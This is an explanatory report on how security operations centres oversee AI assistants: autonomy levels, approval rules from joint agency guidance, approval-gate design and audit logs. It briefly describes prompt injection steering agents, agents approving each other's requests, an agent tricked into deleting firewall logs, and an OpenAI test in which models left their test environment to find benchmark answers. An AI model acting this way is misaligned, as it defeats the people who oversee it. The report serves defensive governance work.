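# Human oversight and audit logging for AI assistants that take part in security decisions

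## What AI assistants do in security work, and what it means to oversee them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for signs of attack and responds to the attacks it finds. These teams have recently begun to give parts of this work to AI assistants, many of which run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some assistants only summarise and advise, while others can close an alert, lock an account or disconnect a computer from the network. Human oversight here means the arrangements that let people approve, stop or reverse what an assistant does. Audit logging means keeping records of what the assistant did, the evidence it acted on and who approved the action, so that people can review it later.

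### From telemetry to recovery

A security operations centre (SOC) works from telemetry, the records that machines and online services continuously produce of events such as sign-ins, program starts and new connections. Detection software compares these records with rules and past behaviour, and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers the records in one place and correlates them. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors individual laptops and servers, and can isolate one from the network on command.

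Somebody then has to triage the alert, which means deciding whether it is harmless, needs investigation or is an attack. Investigation establishes what happened and how far it spread. Containment limits the attack, for instance by suspending an account or isolating a computer, and recovery returns people and machines to normal work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 publications and describes the usual split of labour: Tier 1 analysts do the first triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats.

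The volume of alerts strains this arrangement. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the load at more than 3,000 alerts a day for an enterprise, and cites a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, which may not hold elsewhere, a team with 3,000 alerts a day would see one linked to a real attack roughly every three days. An assistant that closed every alert as harmless would be right 99.99% of the time and catch no attacks, so high overall accuracy is weak evidence that an assistant finds them.

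Security teams can use AI at every step. Language models summarize logs and turn plain-English questions into SIEM searches. Classifiers suppress probable false alarms before any analyst sees them. In triage, models rank and label the remaining alerts. *AI-Augmented SOC* (2025), a survey of LLMs and agents in security work, reports that Microsoft's guided-response tool had a precision of 0.87 (the share of its labels that were right) and a recall of 0.86 (the share of each category that it found). The rate of the worst kind of error, labeling a real attack as benign or a false alarm, was 2.4%.

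During an investigation, an assistant can look up an account's history, check addresses against threat databases and write up a verdict. A SANS briefing describes a Dropzone AI product that investigates odd logins by checking staff calendars for travel plans and messaging the user on Slack or Microsoft Teams to ask about the login. For containment and recovery, assistants recommend or run the response and draft the incident report. Drafting the report carries risk, as an evaluation cited in *AI-Augmented SOC* found that LLMs working alone on incident response often omitted or invented details.

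### Copilots and agents

Suppose someone signs in to an employee's account at 02:40, from a country where she has never worked and on a device new to the company. The SIEM raises an alert. An AI assistant pulls her sign-in history, finds no travel in her calendar, and finds that an unfamiliar program ran on her laptop the previous afternoon. It judges that the account is compromised, meaning an intruder is using it, and proposes two containment actions, suspending the account and isolating the laptop. The assistant may be right. But the employee may also be on a trip that nobody put in the calendar, signing in from a new phone. The unfamiliar program could be one she installed to use the hotel Wi-Fi, and she may have a payment run to finish by morning.

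A copilot's part ends with the recommendation. An analyst reads it and decides whether to suspend the account, using their own access to do so. An agent plans the steps and carries them out with tools, so it can send the two commands itself, with or without a person approving each one.

*The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) traces the development of AI assistants in security work from text-only tools to more autonomous agents. The earliest LLM assistants could not query a log or use a security tool. Later ones could call tools, check the result and choose the next step, and the most ambitious designs take a goal such as "Investigate this breach" and build the whole investigation around it. A product's name doesn't reliably show how autonomous it is. Vinay counts Microsoft Security Copilot, for example, among the systems that show elements of the most autonomous designs.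 An overseer needs to know which permissions the assistant holds. An agent that plans twenty searches but has read-only access cannot lock anyone out, and Vinay recommends read-only access as the default, with manual approval for anything that changes the state of a system.

There is little field evidence on LLMs in SOCs, and most of it concerns copilots. Ndichu and colleagues describe a study of 45 analysts at one organisation who put 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts used it mainly to understand commands (31% of queries) and to write and edit text (22%), and kept the high-stakes decisions for themselves. Microsoft tested Security Copilot with 149 novice analysts and reported that they worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate with it. Ndichu and colleagues caution that the trial was unblinded, that Microsoft was testing its own product and that nobody has independently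 replicated the result.

### Three modes of oversight

A human in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it, while a human on the loop watches the system act and can stop or reverse what it does. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models in software security, distinguishes the two by timing, since a person on the loop sets limits in advance and supervises what happens within them instead of approving each action. Full autonomy goes further than either, and people learn of an action afterwards or not at all. Review after the fact is the version of full autonomy in which people do learn of the action and check it.

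At 02:40, these forms of oversight lead to different results. With a human in the loop, both commands wait until the night analyst opens the case. If that takes forty minutes, a real intruder has forty minutes in the account, while an employee on a business trip notices nothing. With a human on the loop, the agent suspends the account and isolates the laptop at once, and the analyst sees this happen and can undo it. An intruder loses access within seconds, but so does the travelling employee. She stays locked out until the analyst spots the mistake, and restoring her account does not undo the payment run she missed. Under review after the fact, the agent takes the same actions, but nobody reviews them until the morning meeting or the weekly sample, so the employee's own call to the help desk may well be the first check on the decision.

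Which mode suits an action depends largely on how much damage a wrong action would do and how easily people could undo it. The usual definitions tend to obscure errors in which the assistant dismisses a real threat. Suppose it wrongly decides that the 02:40 sign-in is ordinary travel and closes the alert. If only containment actions need approval, the analyst receives no request and the intruder stays in. To catch this error, people have to treat closing an alert as a decision that also needs approval or supervision, or later re-examine a share of the closed alerts.

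### Scales of autonomy

Several authors have arranged these possibilities on a scale. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) models its scale on the levels of driving automation for cars. *AI-Augmented SOC* has a five-level scale that closely follows this one, and Vinay reproduces it.

| Level | Name | What happens to the 02:40 sign-in |
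|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | An analyst reads the logs, decides, and carries out both actions by hand |
| 1 | Assisted | The assistant ranks the alert and recommends both actions; the analyst decides |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | The assistant prepares both actions and runs them once the analyst confirms |
| 3 | Conditionally autonomous | The assistant acts alone on cases it rates as routine and refers uncertain or critical ones to the analyst |
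| 4 | Fully autonomous | The assistant handles the incident through to recovery; people set policy and audit |

The levels are less precise than their numbering implies. In Mohsin and colleagues' example of Level 2, software isolates infected computers automatically and asks for confirmation only before it touches critical servers or privileged accounts. An ordinary employee's laptop could therefore be taken offline without approval, even though the level's full name includes "with Human Approval". At Level 3, analysts in *AI-Augmented SOC* still approve critical actions, whereas in Mohsin and colleagues' version they step in when the AI flags uncertainty or a novel pattern. Mohsin and colleagues also label that level "Human-in-the-Loop" but describe a human on the loop. Knowing that a team runs "at Level 3" is therefore not enough to tell who can stop a suspension.

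Mohsin and colleagues go further and express autonomy as a number between 0 and 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C stands for the complexity of the task, R for its risk, T for the analyst's trust in the AI, and the two λs are weights. Human control is what remains after autonomy, H = 1 − A. For a task of medium complexity (0.5) and high risk (0.8), with both weights at 0.5, trust of 0.2 gives an autonomy of 0.48, which is Level 2. Trust of 0.6 gives 0.74, which is Level 3. At full trust the last bracket is zero, so autonomy equals 1 however risky the task is. That is hard to accept for an action that nobody can undo, and an analyst's stated confidence in a tool is different from the tool's error rate on the action at hand. The formula is more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers autonomy than for configuring real software. *AI-Augmented SOC* also leaves validation of the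 scale to future work.

Ndichu and colleagues use a coarser scheme with three categories, taken from earlier work by Chhetri, Tariq and their co-authors. In automation, the AI runs by itself. In augmentation, it enriches the analyst's work and leaves the decision to a person. In collaboration, each side adapts to the other. For example, an analyst's corrections change how the assistant ranks the next alerts and what it then shows the analyst. Nearly all the research that Ndichu and colleagues sorted fell into automation and augmentation, though they assigned the labels themselves and did not separately check whether different raters would agree. In their view, the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

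The scheme describes how the work is divided, but not when human oversight happens. An agent that suspends the account by itself counts as automation whether an analyst is watching or finds out afterward, so a team that adopts these labels still has to name its mode of oversight separately.

### Why a log is not oversight

Approval and live supervision can change a decision before it does harm, or at least before it does more. A log lets people reconstruct the decision later. Organisations need both because neither can replace the other. If the agent wrongly suspends the travelling employee's account, even a flawless log won't restore her access. If an analyst correctly rejects the suspension and nothing records it, the employee can keep working, but six months later nobody can show who made the decision or whether the analyst had seen the calendar.

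Vinay treats audit logging and human review as separate safeguards. In the more controlled designs, software records every tool call with its parameters, the data it drew on and the result, so the agent's steps can be repeated and audited. These designs still need people to check the agent's conclusions, because an agent can misread the evidence and then send a correctly formed, fully logged command.

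Buyers seem to hold a similar view. Strike48, a company that sells AI agents for SOCs, asked 534 security and IT leaders what they would require before trusting an agent to act autonomously. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 53% named a full audit trail of every action and the data behind it, 46% named technical limits the agent cannot exceed, and 40% named a reliable way to undo any action. The most common answer, at 57%, was accuracy proven over time in their own environment.

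Human oversight depends on the audit log when review happens after the fact. A reviewer on Monday morning has only the log to go on, and if it omits the evidence behind the suspension, the reviewer can establish little more than that the account was offline.

### How far adoption has gone

Strike48's survey, published in November 2026, covered organisations in the UK, Canada and the US with at least 200 employees and a security operations function. 74% of respondents said they had deployed agents in the SOC. 30% of teams let their agents act with high or full autonomy, 23% let them act within defined limits, and 47% had people execute the actions or approve them beforehand. The last group includes both teams that use AI as a copilot and teams whose agents need approval before acting, so the survey doesn't measure how common approval steps are. Strike48 also reports that deployment rose from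 36% in May. The May survey, which the company published as *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), had only 100 respondents, and some of the increase may come from asking different people.

Dropzone AI, which also sells AI agents to SOCs, published its own survey the same month. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents had the technology in full production and that 39% used it for autonomous investigations. The first figure does not contradict Strike48's 74%, because "deployed" can include pilots. The second is not equivalent to Strike48's "high or full autonomy", since an agent can investigate from start to finish without suspending anything. Both companies benefit if buyers believe that their own competitors have already adopted the technology.

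Other vendors' figures depend just as much on what the survey asked. Prophet Security's *One-Third of Security Alerts Go Uninvestigated as AI Adoption Grows* (2026), based on a survey of 250 professionals, found that 40% used AI in daily SOC work and 56% were evaluating or piloting it. Techzine's *AI redt SOC-teams niet van ruis op de lijn* reports that in Vectra AI's survey of 1,450 professionals, 95% of the teams used AI assistants or agents to some degree, while AI handled 17% of the workload on average. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* cites a 2026 survey of 250 leaders and practitioners in which 57% of the teams running AI still required human review of every verdict, and 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically.

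The closest thing to an outside check comes from SANS, which sells training but also writes briefings on vendors' products, including Dropzone AI's. Help Net Security's *The SOC's visibility gap comes down to staffing* (2026) summarises SANS's latest survey, which had 444 responses from people in monitoring and security operations. Around four in five respondents used AI or machine learning tools in their daily work. Only about a third of those teams had built the tools into a defined workflow with governance and consistent validation. The rest adopted them case by case, with no shared rules for using or checking them. If an analyst in one of those teams pastes the 02:40 alert into a chatbot and accepts its answer, the analyst is using a copilot, and the SOC may not know about it.

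## Deciding which actions need human approval

An analyst on the night shift cannot approve everything an assistant does, and few teams would want an assistant that needed permission to read a log. A team therefore has to decide in advance which actions need human approval. Much of the official advice on this comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US jointly wrote and published in May 2026. The guidance is advisory and covers agents in every kind of work, including security.

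### The rules in the joint guidance

The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. For the 02:40 sign-in, impact is what the company loses if suspending the account is a mistake, likelihood is the chance that it is a mistake, and reversibility is how fully and quickly someone can undo the suspension. The guidance has no scale for any of these, so each organisation has to decide where "high impact" begins.

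The agent needs a person's approval before it takes any action above that line. The agencies' examples are system resets, network egress (sending data out of the network) and the deletion of critical records. In particular, they say that requests to delete logs or audit records should be quarantined until a person has reviewed them. For high-stakes actions, they recommend that several agents agree and that a person then approves. Agents that run on the same model and read the same logs can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

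The system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action requires approval. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. If the agent had been free to decide whether the deletion needed approval, it would have based that decision on the insider's innocent-sounding request. The approval rule also has to hold when the agent misapplies it, so it belongs in the agent's permissions and workflow as well as its instructions.

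When a situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and pass the matter to a human reviewer. Huntress, which runs security monitoring for smaller companies, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that findings its agent is not confident in already go straight to human experts. But an agent's confidence is a poor guide on its own. The agencies warn that developers typically train LLMs to produce answers people rate highly, not to recognise when a question lies beyond their knowledge.

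The previous rule forbids the agent from deciding when a person gets involved. The advice to escalate when uncertain is compatible with that rule if the agent's doubt can only add a review. The agent may ask for help if it is unsure about isolating a laptop, but it still has to wait for approval to shut down a server, however sure it is. Operators can also set triggers that don't depend on the agent's confidence, such as a missing data source or two contradictory logs.

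### Seven common actions

The table below illustrates the agencies' criteria by applying them to seven security actions. The agencies do not rate individual actions themselves. A hospital and a software company would fill in the table differently.

| Action | Impact if wrong | Likelihood of error | Reversibility | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | An attack continues unseen | Low per alert, since most are harmless | Easy to reopen, if anyone notices | None for routine types, with people re-examining a sample; approval if the alert concerns an administrator or critical system |
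| Isolating an employee's laptop | One person cannot work | Moderate; travel and new software can look like an intrusion | Minutes | None within set limits; the agent notifies an analyst |
| Suspending an ordinary account | One person loses access to everything | Moderate, for the same reasons | Access returns in minutes, but missed work stays missed | None when the evidence is strong and the person has no critical task; otherwise approval |
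| Suspending an administrator | The company may lose someone it needs to fight the attack | Higher; intruders often use the same tools as administrators | Slow if few others can restore the account | Approval, with someone on call |
| Changing a firewall rule | Anything from one test lab to every customer | Depends on knowing which applications use the rule | Quick for a disabled rule, slow for a deleted one | None for blocking a known malicious domain; approval for production rules and permanent removal |
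| Shutting down a production server | A service stops | Varies with the evidence | The server restarts, but the contents of its memory are gone | Approval |
| Deleting logs | Evidence disappears, including evidence about the agent | Hard to judge, since the request may come from an attacker | None without a copy | Always approval; the request waits in quarantine |

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, also from May 2026 and written for security teams, recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". The next item in the same list allows autonomous actions that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. Read alone, the first item would require approval for every row, since even closing an alert changes a record, and the second row would look too lenient. The two items are consistent if a person can approve a class of actions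 in advance, such as isolating a single employee laptop when a high-confidence detection fires. Vinay recommends manual approval for every change of state, which leaves less room for advance approval.

Reversibility can be hard to judge. Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026), a framework for recording how much authority a team has given its agents, counts an action as reversible only if the agent can restore the earlier state in the same system, without using a saved copy. Isolating a laptop qualifies because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a suspicious process does not, because this erases the process's memory, which may hold the only evidence of what the intruder did. Quarantining a file does not qualify either, because the security product deletes the stored copy after a set number of days.

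A team can sometimes avoid the approval question by choosing a milder action. In Zeltser's firewall example, the agent disables rules unused for 90 days without deleting them, and an engineer approves each permanent removal later. SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC* reports similar advice from Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks, who was describing his employer's products. He prefers to reduce a user's privileges or require further proof of identity while analysts investigate, because isolating computers and disabling accounts is disruptive when the detection is wrong. At 02:40, the agent could end the session and ask for that proof, which the travelling employee can probably supply but an intruder with only her password can't.

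### A simple cost test

The three criteria leave out the delay that approval causes, during which a real attack continues. Comparing the expected harm with and without approval shows when the wait is worthwhile. The formula and all the figures here are illustrative, not drawn from measured incidents.

Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong and H the harm a wrong action does. If the agent acts at once, mistakes cost p × H on average. If it asks first, a reviewer stops a share r of the wrong actions (the catch rate), so mistakes cost only p × (1 − r) × H. But the review itself costs W, and whenever the attack is real, with probability 1 − p, it does damage D during the wait. Asking first is therefore cheaper when

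p × r × H > (1 − p) × D + W

Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers catch 60% of its wrong actions, and each review costs 5 units of the company's currency. The identity server in the second case checks everyone's sign-ins, so shutting it down locks out the whole company.

| | Isolating a laptop | Shutting down a production identity server |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a wrong action (H) | 200 | 1,000,000 |
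| Damage during the wait (D) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Saved by asking, p × r × H | 6 | 30,000 |
| Cost of asking, (1 − p) × D + W | 480 | 19,005 |
| Cheaper choice | Act at once | Ask first |

The laptop result holds by a wide margin. Asking first would be better only if a wrong isolation cost more than 16,000. If the damage built up evenly over a forty-minute wait, an analyst would have to answer within about five seconds to make approval worthwhile. The server result is less robust. It reverses if reviewers catch fewer than 38% of wrong shutdowns, if the agent's error rate falls below about 3.2%, or if the damage during the wait rises above about 31,600. Anyone who uses the test for such a server needs decent estimates of all three.

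For the employee's account, the harm depends on what she is doing that night. If missing the payment run would cost the company 20,000 and the other figures are the same as for the laptop, asking first saves 600 and costs 480. On an ordinary night, it would save almost nothing. The agent can't tell from sign-in logs which kind of night it is. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an organisation's leadership has to name the processes that must not be interrupted, and security specialists then configure the limits.

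Some actions, such as deleting old logs or removing an unused firewall rule, don't have to be completed before an attacker acts. When an agent proposes one of these, D is close to zero, and with the same error and catch rates, approval is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than about 170. There is little reason to let the agent carry out such actions without approval.

Waiting for approval to close an alert also does little damage, because closing is right only when there is no attack. With an assistant that closed every alert, and the 0.01% rate of real attacks that Ndichu and colleagues cite, reviewing every closure would be worth the expense if a missed attack cost more than about 83,000. But at 3,000 alerts a day, the reviews would cost 15,000 a day, and analysts would be doing much of the work that the assistant was meant to take over. Reviewing only a sample would reduce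 the expense and the workload, but it will miss some attacks.

The test treats p as a fixed property of the agent, but an attacker may be able to raise it. Someone who knows that a foreign sign-in triggers a suspension could stage such sign-ins to lock out the finance team on the last day of the quarter. Attackers can also plant text in an email or a log that steers the agent towards a particular action, a technique called prompt injection. Zeltser recommends that where an agent reads untrusted content, a person should approve every action for which a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse. Security agents constantly read such content, so this rule often applies to them. If a team still wants the agent to act alone, Zeltser advises tighter limits on which systems the agent can change.

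The agent also applies the test to one machine at a time. Suppose a faulty detection rule flags a harmless program on 2,000 laptops. Under the formula, the agent should isolate each one immediately, which would cost at least 400,000, or far more if the company can't operate. A cap on the number of machines the agent may isolate in one incident without human approval limits this kind of loss.

The formula leaves out accountability. The agencies want organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises defenders to keep people accountable for outcomes. A company may reasonably insist that a named person decides whether to suspend its chief administrator, even where acting at once gives better results on average. However, reviewers sometimes reject correct actions, so requiring approval works less well than the formula implies.

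### The dispute over speed

Several executives at the March 2026 RSA Conference, a large security industry event, argued that human approval is already too slow. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said intruders now need less than thirty seconds to move beyond the first compromised machine, down from more than ten minutes. Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's head of security, said his company leaves people out of some responses when it is certain that a pattern is harmful. Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of security, wanted people on the loop (supervising the AI) instead of in it (approving each action), because reviewing everything would not scale and would leave staff with the dull job of ticking off an AI's actions.

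The argument also depends on volume. Thoughtworks' *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls* contrasts a reviewer who checks ten outputs a day and can push back with one who faces 100,000 and approves whatever arrives. Slankamenac makes the related complaint in IT-Online that a company can automate an entire investigation and still have the response waiting for one person to approve it.

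Those who think an AI agent must earn its autonomy accept that attacks are getting faster. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the August conference called for defenders to use AI and for humans to oversee high-risk actions. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, told a panel at the RSA Conference that "autonomy is also risk" and that each organisation has to choose how much of it to accept. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a column promoting the vendor Exaforce, describes how successful teams start with an agent that only makes recommendations, then widen its authority as it builds a record of accurate conclusions. The column's main figure, a 95% cut in one customer's average investigation time, is the vendor's own claim. It measures speed, but the decision to let an agent act alone depends on how often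 the agent is wrong.

In terms of the cost test, the advocates of speed think that D is large and r is small, while their opponents think that nobody knows p until a team has measured it. Both can be right. If intruders move on within thirty seconds, even a five-minute approval comes too late to keep them on one laptop. DeSousa, an executive whose company sells security products, gave that figure in a panel remark, so a team should check it against its own incidents. If a team could be as certain as Khalfan, p would be 0 and the test would always favour acting. A match with known malware may come close to that certainty, unlike a strange sign-in at 02:40.

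The two sides disagree less when they discuss particular actions. Slankamenac would let an agent isolate one laptop without approval, but he also wants it to have less authority over actions that are harder to undo, and none over some actions. Few on the other side object to an agent with a good record quickly isolating a laptop. The hard cases are those where waiting and acting wrongly can both do serious harm, such as when an intruder may be using an administrator's account. Temporary measures help most in these cases. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that some protective steps, such as stopping a user from opening more sessions, can start before an investigation ends. This gives an analyst time to decide whether to suspend the account.

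### Low-risk tasks and cyber defence

The joint guidance says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Advice for defenders from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), published the same month, envisages AI running several response playbooks in parallel "at machine speed" while people oversee the high-impact decisions. Later, on 24 July, ASD (2026) responded to an OpenAI test in which models got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a benchmark. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such activity. ASD took the incident as evidence of what agents can do and as a reason to control them more tightly, and wrote that agentic AI could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders".

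The most workable reading of the first piece of advice is that its limit applies to what an agent does unsupervised and to an organisation's first uses of agents. Read literally, the advice would rule out most security agents, because containing an attack is not a low-risk task and even an agent that only reads will see sign-in histories and perhaps private mail. The same document also recommends human approval when agents take part in high-stakes actions, which would make no sense if they never did. The July statement supports the narrower reading, since it recommends beginning with lower-risk uses and extending autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. So does the joint guidance's design advice, which is to stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones by itself.

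That reading explains "low-risk" better than "non-sensitive". An agent that investigates the 02:40 sign-in has to read one employee's records, and requiring approval doesn't make those records less sensitive. A team that goes ahead is departing from the "non-sensitive" part of the advice, but it can at least limit the agent to the records the investigation needs, in line with the agencies' advice on minimum permissions.

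The Australian Signals Directorate expects much of the benefit to come from work that doesn't change any systems, such as correlating alerts, assembling evidence and drafting updates. For recovery, it allows automated playbooks but advises getting human approval before destructive or irreversible steps, including system restoration and data rollback. An agent could therefore reconnect the employee's laptop once it was clean, but would need permission to wipe it.

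### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

The joint guidance recommends "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation continuously evaluates an agent to decide when to extend or cut back its access. ASD says vendors' demonstrations are not enough evidence for these decisions. It tells defenders to test tools in their own environment, with noisy and incomplete data, and to reconsider a tool's role if its output becomes unreliable. Bugal suggests in PCQuest that teams review an autonomous system's decisions especially closely in the first 90 to 180 days. Sophos says it already closes more than half of the cases in its managed service autonomously.

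*The Security Autonomy Matrix* gives teams a routine for making these decisions. A team keeps a table with a row for each workflow, recording how much autonomy the agent has, who is accountable, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible and what would prompt the team to review the decision. The autonomy levels run from 0 to 4, much like those of Mohsin and colleagues, but the team sets them separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. For example, an agent can read logs at level 4 but need approval for every deletion at level 2. If an action falls into two classes, the lower level applies.

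Zeltser's sample row for isolating computers, which uses invented values, works as follows:

- At the start, an analyst approves each isolation. The head of incident response approves any that involve a server or more than five workstations.
- After a quarter of accurate isolations, the agent may act alone on high-confidence detections, up to five workstations per incident.
- Two false isolations in a quarter are a signal to bring back approval for each one.
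- The permission has an expiry date. If nobody renews it, approval returns until somebody does.
- A significant change of model or version reopens the decision, because the agent earned its record under the old one.

Only the person accountable for the workflow may raise the assistant's level of autonomy, however good its record is. A short version of the scheme that SANS published makes the same point about earned autonomy, and adds that teams can often extend that autonomy by making an action easier to undo.

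A quarter without mistakes may be weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it seems. An agent with a true error rate of 5% would still isolate twenty laptops without a mistake more than a third of the time. It takes about 300 isolations without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. In a large company, however, a fixed limit on the number of errors can be too strict. Slankamenac suggests that leadership might accept false positives in 1–2% of automatic actions. At 500 isolations a quarter, that means five to ten mistakes, well above the two that would trigger a demotion. Teams therefore need to consider the error rate together with the number of actions behind it. The record also depends on how carefully analysts check the isolations, because a wrong one that they miss will count as a success.

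An agent's good results on one action are weak evidence of how it will perform on another. If an agent has correctly isolated 300 employee laptops, a team that extends its authority to servers still starts with no record of how it performs on them. The same applies when the kind of attack changes, or the logs that the agent reads.

Many organisations have not written down what their agents may do. Zeltser cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy. Withdrawing an agent's autonomy in an emergency also takes preparation. *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, describes a 2026 poll in which 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident.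 Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour, but in that time an agent could isolate many laptops by mistake.

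## How an approval gate works

An approval gate is software that blocks an agent's action, such as suspending an account, until an authorised person approves it. Without this enforcement, the agent could act without asking, even if a rule requires it to ask. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on approvals for AI agents, sets two conditions for an approval to protect anything. Someone who takes over the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that then runs. The paper cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time, and argues that most approvals in use fail one of the two conditions.

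Suppose that the finance department has flagged tonight's payment run, so the company's policy requires approval before the agent suspends the employee's account.

### The proposal and the policy

The agent first has to describe its proposed action in a form that software can check. "Contain the compromised account" is too vague. A usable proposal specifies the operation, the account's permanent identifier, whether to end open sessions and how long the suspension lasts. If the agent submits only a summary, the analyst's approval doesn't determine which command the agent runs. The summary could describe one account while the command disables the whole finance group, perhaps because of prompt injection.

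Software outside the model then compares the proposal with a fixed policy. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes applying the rules that forbid actions first, then the rules that allow them, and sending anything neither set covers to a person. At 02:40, the software lets the agent isolate the laptop at once, because that falls within limits the team set in advance, and sends the proposed suspension to the night analyst. If the agent asked to widen its own permissions, the software would block the request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say agents should never modify their own privileges.

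Telling the model to ask for approval is a poor substitute for a policy that it cannot override. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them rule on 150 cases five times each. They let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attempts to get around the rules. These figures overstate the failure somewhat, because they count a model's request for confirmation as if someone had granted it. The models were also inconsistent, and their five answers to a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

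An approval gate can also apply to an agent that only reads data. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) describes a design in which the model proposes and explains a search of the security logs, and a separate program, the broker, decides whether to run it. The broker limits the time window and the number of rows because even a read-only search can expose private data or run up a large bill.

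### What the reviewer sees

The analyst needs to see the evidence, the exact target, the effect and the way back. For the 02:40 sign-in, the screen might show:

- **Action:** suspend account 48213 and end its open sessions, for up to four hours.
- **Observed:** a sign-in from a new country on a new device, no trip in the calendar, and an unfamiliar program on the laptop the previous afternoon.
- **Assistant's interpretation:** an intruder is using the account.
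- **Effect:** the employee loses email, files and the payment system, with a payment run due by morning.
- **Way back:** the analyst can restore access in minutes, but not a missed payment run.

The gate should generate the first line of the approval message from the command itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* points out that a message written by the agent can mislead the reviewer even if it arrives on a separate device.

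*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, suggests showing the reviewer which sources influenced the proposed action. If that list included an email from outside the company, the reviewer would have reason to suspect prompt injection. Reviewers also need more choices than yes and no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve an action, reject it or edit its details first. An edited action is a new action, so the gate should check it against the policy again.

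### Evidence and interpretation

According to De La Cruz and colleagues, an assistant may explain its reasoning but "should not convert its interpretation into a verified incident finding". In a case file, this means recording observations and interpretations in separate fields. Anyone can check in the log that the device is new, so that is an observation, but the presence of an intruder is an interpretation until a named analyst confirms it. Even "she is not travelling" is an interpretation, since the assistant has observed only that her calendar shows no trip.

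If the file records the account as compromised before the evidence supports it, the next agent to read the file may treat that as fact and propose isolating every machine its owner has used. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar failure, in which agents accept another agent's invented output as true and pass it on.

Approving the suspension doesn't confirm the interpretation either. An analyst may think a break-in unlikely and still suspend the account as a precaution. Software that marks the compromise as confirmed whenever someone approves containment would then wrongly count the assistant's interpretation as correct in its accuracy record.

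De La Cruz and colleagues also want assistants to treat log text as evidence and never as instructions, because attackers can write some of it, including file names and email subjects. Nobody has yet tested their framework in production. It leaves isolating devices and disabling accounts to separate governance, but the rule about findings still matters for those actions because suspending an account depends on the same interpretation.

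### Who may approve, and which agent is asking

Separation of duties is an old accounting control that prevents anyone from both proposing and approving a sensitive operation. For an agent, this means its credentials must not work on the approval system. The analyst signs in with a personal account and a second factor, ideally on a device the agent can't control. An assistant that runs inside the analyst's browser session may be able to press the approve button itself. A one-time code doesn't solve this if it isn't tied to a specific action, because an attacker can relay the code to approve something else.

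Agents can also get around the separation by approving each other's requests, a weakness Jing takes from an industry analysis. A second agent's agreement may be useful advice, but it shouldn't count as the person's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance recommends dividing work among agents, with separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting. Text that an attacker plants in an email then reaches a reading agent that can't suspend anyone, though that agent's summary could still mislead the agent that can.

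None of this works if several agents share an account. The log would show that "soc-automation" suspended the employee, but nobody could tell which agent, or which analyst's script, had sent the command. Disabling the account to stop one faulty agent would also stop the others. The same guidance therefore calls for giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, listing them in a registry, and denying access to any agent or key not listed there.

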